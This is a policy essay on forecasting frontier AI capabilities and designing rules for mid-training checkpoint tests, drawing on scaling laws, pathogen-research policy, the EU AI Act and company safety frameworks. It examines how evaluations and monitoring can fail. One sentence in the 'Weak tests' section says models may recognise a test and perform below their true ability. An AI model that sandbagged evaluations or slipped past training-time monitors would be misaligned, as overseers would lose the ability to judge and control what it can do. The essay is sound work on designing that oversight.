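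Loss was a much better guide to the capability of Anthropic's models in 2026. 机器之心 gives the loss and score for seven of them, from Fable 5 (loss 0.250, score 169.9) to an unreleased model from November (0.225 and 186.3). A straight line fitted to the seven has a typical error of just under 2 points. One clear exception is an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. The fit is also good partly because the line was fitted to the same models it is supposed to predict. Still, it suggests that loss can be a decent guide to capability while a company's post-training changes only gradually.

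Ivanov tried to separate the two effects. The study took 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. It fitted the equation

score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where log-perplexity is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c comes out at 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is how fast scores rose among models with the same loss. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year overall, and the ratio of the two rates gives the estimate of about one half mentioned earlier.

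A developer that relied on last year's relation between loss and capability would therefore forecast about 7 points too low. It could add 7 points to correct for this, but that correction assumes post-training will keep improving at the same rate. The assumption would have failed badly in 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned soon afterwards that laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China were largely written on the premise that scaling up pretraining was the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods.

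All these figures are averages over many tasks. Nobody seems to have a comparable record of forecasting particular skills. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its loss curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### When forecasts from small models succeed

Some forecasts of benchmark scores have been accurate. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted a 70-billion-parameter ByteDance model's scores on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55%. They first grouped the benchmark questions by how performance on them changed as models grew. They then set aside the groups that did not improve smoothly, fitted curves to the rest, and used those curves to estimate the score on each full benchmark.

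Forecasts without this kind of sorting are less consistently accurate. Researchers used a series of much smaller models to predict how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on eight benchmarks. Their predictions were within 2 points on four benchmarks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The scores they predicted badly also tended to fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next in the same run, so part of the error came from instability in the scores themselves.

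*Signal and Noise* (2025) treats a benchmark as a good basis for forecasts if the differences between better and worse models are large compared with the random variation within a single run. Some benchmarks fail for the more basic reason that small models do no better than chance on them. If every trial model scores 25% on a four-choice test, the developer has no trend to extend.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which compares models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models. Averages over several tasks are steadier. Measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, are also steadier, since they can improve long before the model starts choosing that answer.

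An average over eight general benchmarks is fairly predictable, but it could stay almost the same while one dangerous skill went from useless to useful. This is awkward for a regulator because the tests a drafter would most like to use measure single skills, often through long chains of actions on which small models score close to zero.

The forecaster also has to know how people will use the model. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models performance as a function of both training compute and the amount of relevant text in the prompt. Performance improves with more relevant text, up to a limit. The method worked for two Llama 2 models and for others covering a thousandfold range of compute. But a developer applying the method before training would have to specify how much relevant text users will supply, and could lower the forecast by assuming very little.

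Agents are harder to forecast because their scores also depend on the software around the model. Apollo Research tested six forecasting methods on past models. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a score. Using a method of the second kind, based on release date, the team forecast in February 2025 that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The best published score at that time was about 81%. The forecast was reasonably close, but it assumed a lot of work on that surrounding software. The team forecast 54% for agents with little such work, so the assumption about effort mattered far more than the error in the forecast.

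Reinforcement learning remains difficult to forecast even once it has started. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the first 20% of each, together with its settings and code. They scored each forecast by the formula

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of assuming that nothing changes)

so that a perfect forecast gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. On loss curves, the best language model reached 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On the rewards that models earned in reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. The best forecasts of reward thus still had 57% of the error of simply assuming that the reward would stay where it was. No method could reliably tell which runs would fail.

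Zhao and colleagues also found that showing the forecaster related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. A developer that has trained several similar models can therefore forecast the next one fairly well. Its forecasts are likely to be worst when it tries something new, and an authority would most want to hear about those runs.

Developers cannot declare capability in advance for most of the training runs that anybody would want to regulate, which is discouraging for anyone drafting a rule. Suppose a rule applies to models that score 150 or more, and a developer can forecast the effect of pretraining to within 2 points. If new post-training methods could add as much as they did between GPT-4o and o3, the developer could be sure of staying below 150 only if it expected a score of about 126 without them.

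### How US pathogen policy deals with unpredictable results

When nobody can know a result in advance, legal duties often depend on what a reasonable person would have expected. American policy on dangerous pathogens has applied this standard to research since at least 2012, and nearly every part of it has caused problems.

Biologists have faced this problem too. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice added a gene to the mousepox virus. To their surprise, the altered virus killed mice that are normally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated. Two other scientists then published a letter in the *Journal of Virology* titled "Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted".

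A US government policy of March 2012 covered pathogen research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to have certain listed effects or to produce knowledge that others could misuse. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services added a framework for funding research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are viruses and other agents that scientists have made more transmissible or more harmful. Research needed a special review by the department if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the framework for not explaining this phrase. By then, funding agencies had referred only three projects for the review.

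The White House published a broader policy in May 2024 that did define "reasonably anticipated". A result meets the definition if people with the relevant scientific expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but a result they consider technically possible yet highly unlikely doesn't count. Because the test is what other experts would expect, an investigator cannot avoid review just by personally doubting the result. The policy gives no number for "non-trivial", so one expert might read it as 1% and another as 20%.

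The policy lists the results that matter, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. Investigators assess their own proposals first, their institutions check the assessment, and the funding agency decides whether the work may proceed and with what precautions. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a listed result, the investigator has to stop, report it and wait for a review.

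An earlier case shows how this can go wrong. In 2016, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance continue work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, on the condition that researchers stop all experiments with any altered virus that grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain and send NIH the data. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately. NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in its April 2018 annual report, and the two disagreed about whether the measurements showed tenfold growth. EcoHealth's next annual report arrived almost two years late.

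The condition was about as precise as such a rule can be, with a number, a comparison and an instruction to stop. But it did not specify clearly enough how to measure growth or on which day of the infection to measure it, and NIH relied on the researchers to report the results. A rule about AI capability would need to specify the equivalent details, such as which test to use, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use.

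President Trump signed an executive order on this research on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order required the White House's science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and required agencies to suspend federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" until then. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. Under the order, institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

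The order's definition drops foreseeability. It covers research with potentially significant consequences for society that would "seek or achieve" one of seven listed results. "Seek" is a test of intention, like the one in California's AI law, and "achieve" applies only once the result has occurred. Research expected to produce a dangerous result only as a side effect isn't clearly covered by either word until that happens. This gap would be much larger for AI, because developers rarely set out to build a model that can help with biological weapons but may well expect that ability as a by-product of making the model better at biology.

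### A foreseeability test for AI

A similar rule for AI would require notice if a competent forecaster, with the information the developer had before the run, would have given the finished model at least a certain chance of reaching a listed capability. The developer can estimate this chance beforehand, even though the capability itself is known only afterwards. The rule would therefore be an ex ante test, though a soft one. It would also need to require developers to stop and report when a model reaches the capability unexpectedly.

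The required chance greatly affects whether a developer would have to give notice. The table shows the lowest central forecast that would require notice, assuming the listed capability is a score of 150 and forecast errors follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Notice if the chance is at least 10% | Notice if the chance is at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 147.4 | 150 |
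| 5 points | 143.6 | 150 |
| 10 points | 137.2 | 150 |

If the law required notice only when the result was more likely than not, uncertainty would make no difference to when notice was due, and a developer with a very poor forecast would have no reason to improve it. Under a 10% standard, a developer that knows little would have to give notice earlier than one that knows a lot. The pathogen policy's "non-trivial likelihood" is closer to the 10% standard, which seems right for a danger of this size, though a specific number would be better.

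The comparison with pathogens has limits. A virologist can often reason from a particular mutation to a particular effect, as critics of the mousepox experiment did, but nobody can do this for a step of pretraining. AI forecasters have to rely on trends, and a few companies hold most of the relevant data, so few independent experts could say what was foreseeable. The pathogen rules also work mainly through federal grants. AI companies pay for their own training, so a legislature would have to impose the duty on them.

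A foreseeability rule might also cover more than its drafters intend. A company that trains a model to be better than any before it can hardly rule out new abilities in hacking or biology, so a 10% standard, read literally, could cover every frontier run. That would be acceptable for a duty to notify, since a few companies would each file a few notices a year. But a prohibition with the same standard would amount to a ban on frontier training, and a legislature that wanted such a ban could write it more clearly as a limit on compute.

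### The EU's moving line

EU law already has a capability test, although the compute threshold gets most of the attention. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under the Act, a model with such capabilities poses systemic risk if its actual or reasonably foreseeable effects are serious enough.

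A developer can't know in advance where this line will be because it depends on what other companies do during the run. Suppose a developer began a run in June 2026 and correctly forecast that its model would score 172, about 2 points above Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month. By early December, Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4, so the new model would have been more than 7 points behind. Anthropic also had an unreleased model that scored 186.3. The definition doesn't say whether capabilities are "recorded" if only the company that built the model knows about them. If they are, another developer couldn't know where the line was even on the day its own run finished.

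The definition is easier for the leading company to apply. If it plans to beat its own best model, which is also the best in the world, it expects to cross the line. The definition is difficult mainly for companies slightly behind, which need to predict both their own results and their rivals'.

A relative line is also questionable because, as the best models improve, a model of fixed ability drops out of the definition without becoming any less dangerous. The harm from a cyberattack on a hospital does not depend on whether the attacker used that year's best model or the previous year's.

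The presumption at 10^25 FLOP avoids most of these difficulties at the start of a run, because the developer only has to estimate how much compute the run will use. A provider that disputes the result bears the burden of proof.

To rebut the presumption, the provider sends its arguments with the notice. According to Paul, Weiss, these should include the capabilities the model has achieved or is likely to achieve, supported by benchmark results or forecasts from scaling analyses. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design and size, its training data and methods, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the tools and context length they expect it to use. Including tools and context length is sensible because both can change a score so much. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class.

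In one variant of the example run, synthetic data brought the total to 1.2×10^25 FLOP. If the developer forecast a score of 150 with a standard deviation of 10, it could make a fairly strong case, because the best released model would be almost three standard deviations higher. If it forecast 170 with the same uncertainty, the chance of matching the best model would be about 17%, and the Commission should probably refuse. This arithmetic assumes that the index fairly summarizes what matters. A model that was weak overall but unusually good at virology could pass this test and still be a serious risk.

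The exemption is provisional because the provider must notify the Commission again if an accepted forecast turns out wrong. This is better than refusing all forecasts or letting one forecast determine the model's status permanently.

The option to rebut makes a low compute threshold easier to accept. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for American thresholds to be lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. A lower threshold would cover more ordinary models. In Europe, the developers of those models can try to argue for an exemption, but the California and New York laws have no such procedure.

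### Avoiding knowledge

If a duty depends on what a developer expects, the easiest way to avoid it is to have no expectations. A company could stop forecasting capabilities, or tell its researchers not to write their forecasts down.

The doctrine of willful blindness in American criminal law is narrow. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a person is willfully blind only if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The doctrine would not cover a company that neglected to make a forecast, and it might not cover one that thought the danger was 20% likely.

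An objective standard, based on what a competent forecaster would have expected, closes most of this gap because it applies whether or not the company consulted one. The standard should include the company's private information, since otherwise a developer with alarming results from its trial runs could use outsiders' ignorance as an excuse. It should also use only what was known before the run. Once a model has turned out to be dangerous, almost everybody will think the danger was easy to foresee, and an honest developer needs some protection from that hindsight.

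A duty to forecast would provide such protection. Before starting, the developer would file its expected scores, the uncertainty and the results of its trial runs, so a court could later see what it knew. If a trial run cost 1% as much as the full run, then even if post-training and testing tripled that, the total would be only about 3% of the cost of the full run. Small developers far from any threshold could be exempt. The duty would also be easy to enforce, because an authority can tell at once whether a company has filed a forecast, whereas it might take years of litigation to establish what the company believed.

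### Choosing the benchmark and the forecaster

A developer that must forecast can still pick a test that makes the forecast reassuring. If its last model scored 92% on a benchmark, it can promise with certainty that the next will gain no more than 8 points. It could also choose a test so hard that every model fails. Or it could choose a good test but lower the forecast by assuming poor tools. Apollo Research's forecasts were 54% or 87% depending on that assumption.

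The authority should therefore choose the tests and fix the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of effort. It would need to replace tests as models became too capable for them. It should also ask for a forecast on the whole of each test, because the questions that are hardest to predict could be the dangerous ones. Xu and colleagues set erratic questions aside, which is a legitimate way to make a forecast but could leave those out. It seems best to combine one broad index with several tests of particular skills. The index would give a reliable figure, and the narrow tests would at least require the developer to state what it expected, however unsure it was.

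Kaplan makes a related point about the index, according to 机器之心. A developer can make its model's measured loss worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't choose models by their loss. To get a worse capability score, it has to make a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors can catch lies. This is an advantage of testing finished models, but it doesn't extend to forecasts, which a developer can lower without giving anything up.

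This leaves the developer free to hire a forecaster whose predictions are always low. Such forecasters exist in any field, and they may be sincere. An authority can discourage the practice by scoring forecasts against results. The Brier score, a standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. Suppose that four models out of ten reach a listed capability. A forecaster who said 5% every time would score 0.36, and one who said 40% would score 0.24.

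There are too few large runs to show quickly which forecasters are accurate. If each of four models has a 20% chance of reaching the capability, there is a 41% chance that none of them does, and a forecaster who said 5% will then look better than one who said 20%. An authority could learn faster by scoring the predicted values on every test, for smaller runs as well as large ones. It could also keep a record for each forecaster across all the companies that hire them. The results would not be independent, but the authority would soon notice a forecaster who was 10 points too low on most tests for most clients.

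An authority could also make its own forecasts. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on data from public training runs. It predicted loss curves as well as the best commercial language model, but was worse at predicting rewards in reinforcement learning. An authority with access to many companies' records could train a better model and compare its forecasts with the companies' own. If the two differed widely, the developer would have to explain why or give notice anyway.

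An honest mistake in forecasting should not be an offense. If companies were fined for wrong forecasts, they would exaggerate every risk and the notices would soon be worthless. It is enough to require a larger margin from developers whose forecasts have been too low. The duty to stop and report would apply whatever the forecast had been, so a company that hired the most cautious forecaster it could find would gain some time but would still have to stop and report when the model reached the capability.

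## Tests at checkpoints during training

A developer that cannot forecast a capability can still promise to test for it at agreed points. Under a checkpoint rule, the developer starts the run on a declared plan and tests the model at fixed stages. If a result crosses a set threshold, the developer must pause or take on new duties, such as strengthening security or notifying the authority. An honest developer can follow this rule because it knows before the run starts when the tests will happen and what it must do after each possible result, even though it doesn't know what the results will be. How much protection the rule gives depends on how much the model can improve between tests.

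### One cycle

Suppose the example run has a test due at 2×10^24 FLOP, which it reaches on the sixth day. The training software saves a checkpoint, and engineers copy it to a separate group of chips and prepare it for testing. Testers measure a skill, such as breaking into computer networks, using the tools and number of attempts the plan specifies. They compare the score with a stopping line, which is lower than the level the rule treats as dangerous. If the score is below the line, training continues until the next test. If it is above, the developer stops or takes on the stricter duties.

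A rule could let training continue during the tests, as long as nobody uses the newer model and the stopping line allows for the extra compute. Leaving the main cluster idle for three days would cost about $1.4 million, while training for those three days would add about 10^24 FLOP.

### How far a run can get between tests

If tests come at each fourfold rise in compute, a run can reach up to four times the compute at which the model became dangerous before anyone notices. Suppose the model in the example run becomes dangerous just after it passes the test at 2×10^24 FLOP. The next test is at 8×10^24 FLOP, about 17 days later, and a thief could copy the model on any of those days.

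| A test at each | Last test before 8×10^24 FLOP | Days until the test at 8×10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold rise | 4×10^24 FLOP | 12 |
| Fourfold rise | 2×10^24 FLOP | 17 |
| Sixfold rise | 1.3×10^24 FLOP | 19 |

Even a rule that requires a test at every doubling of compute leaves 12 days without one, because the last doubling takes half the run. The gaps also grow as the run goes on. On this cluster, a fourfold rise from 5×10^23 to 2×10^24 FLOP takes about 4 days, but a fourfold rise from 8×10^24 to 3.2×10^25 would take 69 days.

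Testing at fixed multiples of compute makes sense for predicting ability, which tends to rise by a similar amount with each doubling of compute. It makes less sense for theft, because that risk depends on how many days a dangerous model sits on the company's servers. A rule could cover both by requiring a test at each fourfold rise in compute or each week, whichever comes first. The example run would then have a test on day 14 and another on day 21, when it would have used only 1.5 times as much compute as on day 14.

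### Setting the stopping line

Let D be the score at which a model becomes dangerous and g the largest gain expected before the developer can next stop the run. A model that scores just under the stopping line S could reach S + g by then. To keep it from passing D, the line has to be at

S = D − g

Suppose each tenfold rise in compute adds 12 points on a capability index, and 150 is the danger line. With tests at each fourfold rise, the score can increase by 12 × log₁₀(4), or 7.2 points, between tests, so the stopping line is 142.8. With tests at each twofold rise, the stopping line is 146.4.

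If training continues during the tests, g has to account for that compute too. If tests take place at each r-fold rise in compute, a test at C takes t days, and the cluster delivers R FLOP a day, compute can grow by a factor of r + Rt/C before the next decision. For three days of testing after the checkpoint at 2×10^24 FLOP, this factor is about 4.5 instead of 4, which lowers the stopping line to 142.1.

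Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for its DeepMind models, uses the same reasoning without the arithmetic. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for this safety buffer, Google may test more often or change the thresholds.

A wide margin will also stop some harmless models. A model that would have finished at 145 would never have been dangerous, but it would cross the line at 142.8. To avoid this, the rule could require more tests at that score instead of a halt. If the developer then tested at each 20% rise in compute, the score would be expected to rise by at most about 1 point between tests, so the developer would not have to stop until about 149.

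The weakness of any such calculation is its estimate of the largest gain. K2's largest model gained 14 points on a science benchmark during midtraining, with only about 5% more compute. Neither a fourfold nor a twofold rule would have required a test during that time. As well as scheduling tests by compute, a rule should therefore require one before and after each change to a new kind of data or training.

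### Why a checkpoint reads low

A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually performs worse than the same model would if the developer finished training it properly. One reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Large adjustments improve the model quickly but keep overshooting the best values. Developers therefore make the adjustments smaller near the end of a run, and the loss often falls sharply when they do.

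In 2024, Shengding Hu and colleagues developed a family of small models called MiniCPM. They kept the learning rate constant for most of a run and lowered it only in a short final stage. Loss fell rapidly in that stage and ended at or below the loss of a model whose learning rate had declined throughout training. A final stage of about 10% of the training tokens was enough to achieve this, but 2.5% was too little.

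Test scores can also change a lot. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta describes lowering the learning rate while training on a small amount of high-quality data. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 24% on a set of school mathematics problems and by 6.4% on harder competition problems. The better data may account for part of the gain. The improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model, so a tester can't correct every checkpoint by adding the same number of points.

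The high learning rate could raise a checkpoint's loss by a large amount compared with how much the loss falls between tests. Under the 2022 scaling law, a finished version of the example model would have a loss of about 1.90 at 2×10^24 FLOP and 1.85 at 8×10^24. If the high learning rate added 0.03 to the first checkpoint's loss, that checkpoint would have the same loss as a finished model trained with about half as much compute.

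A test at a checkpoint can also miss capabilities because the checkpoint has had no post-training. The model may continue text well but be poor at following instructions or using tools. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much such a test can miss.

Testers can correct for much of this by branching off a copy of the checkpoint. They lower the copy's learning rate over a little more training, put it through a standard round of post-training and test the result, while the main run continues at its high learning rate. Developers already lower a checkpoint's learning rate in this way for their own purposes. To judge new datasets, Meta took a half-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, about half a percent of the tokens it had trained on so far.

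Longer branches cost more. At 2×10^24 FLOP, a 10% branch would occupy the whole example cluster for 14 hours and cost about $280,000. A half-percent branch would occupy 500 chips for the same 14 hours and cost about $14,000. If the developer tested at each 20% rise in compute between 2×10^24 and 8×10^24 FLOP, it would need eight branches. At 10% each, they would together use about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or 41% as much compute as the run. At half a percent each, they would use about 2% as much.

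It therefore seems reasonable to use short branches for frequent tests and longer ones for the main tests. The longer branches may also waste less training than they seem to, since Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that developers can raise the learning rate again and continue the main run from the finished branch.

Post-training is harder to imitate. Olmo 3's took about 9 days, too long to repeat at every test, so a developer would need a shorter version. It would also have to use an existing recipe, since it may not have designed the new one yet. Using Ivanov's estimate that scores rise by about 7 points a year among models with the same loss, a six-month-old recipe would make the checkpoint read about 3.5 points low. If b is this remaining shortfall and e is the error in the test itself, the stopping line becomes

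S = D − g − b − e

With g = 7.9, b = 3.5 and e = 2, it is 136.6 instead of 150. A new kind of post-training, like the one behind o1, could still exceed this margin.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

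### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

Providers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk and treats model evaluations as integral to a model's whole lifecycle. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, providers following the Code carry out lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" and a full assessment before they put the model on the market.

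Providers choose their own trigger points, which can be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. They have to describe and justify these choices in their safety frameworks. The lighter tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment, so providers can run them often.

Providers also decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must do so in advance. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, this prevents them from changing their tolerance just before deciding whether to release a model. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, they must take corrective action immediately, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

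Letting companies choose their own trigger points is useful because they train in different ways, but it could leave long gaps between tests. If the developer of the example run chose the end of pretraining as its only trigger point, the first test would come on day 23. The Commission could ask each provider to show that its stopping line is low enough for the gaps between its tests. A provider that wanted fewer tests would then have to accept a wider margin.

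### What replaced the compute multiples

The leading companies' first safety policies set much more definite intervals for testing. Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first framework, a few months later, required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

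Effective compute was a sensible unit because it accounted for better algorithms, but it was difficult to calculate and suited pretraining best. When OpenAI later revised its framework, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it moved to automated tests that it could run more frequently. Improvements without major training runs were a good reason to stop relying on compute multiples alone, but OpenAI could have kept its twofold rule as a minimum and added tests for improvements that used little compute.

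Anthropic also changed what happens after a worrying result. Its first policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026 because, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also concluded that it could not yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

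Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In an example in its policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year, which would mean 1.7-fold to threefold growth between reports, less than the old fourfold interval. If progress doubled in speed, as the policy defines it, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, or threefold to ninefold between reports. A calendar interval therefore becomes less strict as progress speeds up.

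The reports cover models that the public or Anthropic's staff already use, so they cannot replace tests in the middle of a run. The example cluster could complete almost four runs of 8×10^24 FLOP in three months. The reports also describe the situation up to a month before publication, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers a long delay at the current pace. The August 2026 report included a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's own researchers. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model scored 62.8%.

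| | When tests come | What follows a worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At trigger points that the provider chooses, and before release | Corrective action |
| Anthropic | Reports every three to six months on models in use, with extra analyses for much riskier ones | Executives decide whether development and use can continue |
| OpenAI | Before deployment; possibly during development | Safeguards during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level |
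| Google | At various checkpoints, after post-training runs and before the first external release | A response plan; adequate security before further development |

Company policies differ as much in what they require after a test result as in timing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it. Google requires protections against misuse only for external release, but also considers whether its security is adequate for further development. Stronger security is a sensible response during a run, since theft is the main way outsiders could misuse an unreleased model.

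METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies' policies have provisions on testing frequency and eight have conditions for halting development plans. But a provision can be loose. OpenAI's governance framework describes an assessment process that "may take place" during development, which leaves the company free to wait until the end.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

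In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the halt: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

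OpenAI applied stricter rules when the evidence about Astra was only preliminary, as a safety margin requires. It also resumed work in stages, restarting each job once that job met the new security requirements. A rule could similarly let a developer whose checkpoint fails a test continue first with a smaller run, and return to full scale only when it has evidence that its safeguards work. But the smaller run would not reveal abilities that appear only at full scale.

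OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which runs continuously rather than at checkpoints. Software watches the model's internal activity and actions during reinforcement learning for signs of unauthorized access or data theft. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In the hour these two steps allow, the cluster in the example run would perform only about 1.4×10^22 FLOP.

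By November, OpenAI could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese press report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). But monitoring detects only what a model does. A model that could design a cyberattack but never tried to would set off no alarm, so a developer would still need tests at checkpoints. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the compute of the activity it covers.

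### Choosing a convenient moment

A developer that chooses when to test can pick a moment when the model looks weak, such as just before lowering the learning rate or switching to better data. It could also take advantage of random variation, like the brief drop in a smaller K2 model's scores. Testers can guard against this by testing several neighboring checkpoints and using the highest score.

Splitting the work into small rounds is a problem here too. Ten rounds of reinforcement learning that each add 15% to the model's total compute raise it fourfold, so the rule should count all compute since the last tested version of the model.

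Surprise tests would make it harder for a developer to prepare for a particular date. The authority could order one at any time, and the developer would have to save the current checkpoint within, say, an hour. But surprise tests could not replace scheduled ones, because the stopping line depends on a guaranteed maximum interval between tests. If the chance of an order were one in seven each day, a developer would still have a 7% chance of getting through the 17 days from 2×10^24 to 8×10^24 FLOP without one.

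### Weak tests

A developer could test on time but make little effort to find a dangerous skill. Suppose a model can break into a certain network on 5% of attempts. A test of ten attempts would miss this skill 60% of the time, while a test of a hundred would miss it only 0.6% of the time. Giving the model fewer tools or poorer prompts would also make the skill easier to miss. Models may also recognize a test and perform below their true ability.

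As with forecasts, the plan should specify the test conditions in advance. It should also treat an inconclusive result as a failure until further tests give a clear result, much as OpenAI has sometimes done. Otherwise a developer would benefit from running tests too small to find anything.

Outside evaluators would have less reason to go easy on the model. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Google's policy is weaker on this point. A newsletter's analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the policy for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. Outsiders also need enough time and the finished branch, since even a careful evaluator would get a low score with only a raw checkpoint.

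### Untested branches

A developer could pass a test with one version of a model and then continue training another. For instance, it might return to a checkpoint from before the test, train it on better data and never test the result. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is often legitimate, as it was for the K2 team, so a rule can't simply forbid it. Permission to continue could instead apply only to the tested checkpoint and the declared plan. A developer that started a new branch would have to test it before the compute used since the branch's last tested ancestor exceeded the normal interval between tests.

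Retained checkpoints would let an authority verify a developer's account of a training run. Each time the developer saved a checkpoint, it would file a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later ask for two neighboring checkpoints, check them against their hashes, and repeat the training between them to see whether the first leads to the second. Yonadav Shavit proposed a system along these lines in 2023. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector would have to allow for small differences between the repeated result and the saved checkpoint.

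Repeating part of the run and storing checkpoints would both be cheap compared with the run itself. If the example run had 450,000 steps, like K2's, repeating 250 of them would take the cluster about 18 minutes and cost about $6,000. For a model of this size, a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes up roughly 2.8 terabytes. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, but kept only every tenth and filed hashes of the rest, it would need about 500 terabytes of storage, which would cost around $10,000 a month at $20 per terabyte.

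The stored checkpoints would be useful even if nobody cheated. If the finished model had a dangerous skill, testers could test the earlier versions to find out when the skill appeared and how quickly it improved. This would give them a measured value of g for the next run. They could also retest old checkpoints when better tools became available. But a thief could steal any stored copy of a dangerous model, so the developer should encrypt the copies and keep them offline, with no single employee able to open them.

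### Pressure to pass

Halting a cluster is expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to want the model to pass. For the example run, a two-week halt would cost about $6.7 million if the chips stayed idle, compared with $11 million for the whole run. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A developer might therefore reinterpret a bad score or decide that it had set the stopping line too low. Google's policy allows it to update an alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level. That judgment may be correct in a particular case, but the company has the most reason to make it when the existing threshold would delay its work.

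OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report, another member of staff would write a dissenting report looking for flaws, and each of the senior leaders reviewing the case could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time. The automatic stop is probably the strongest of these measures, because nobody has to decide to accept the cost of stopping, whereas the leaders with vetoes work for a company that wants the model.

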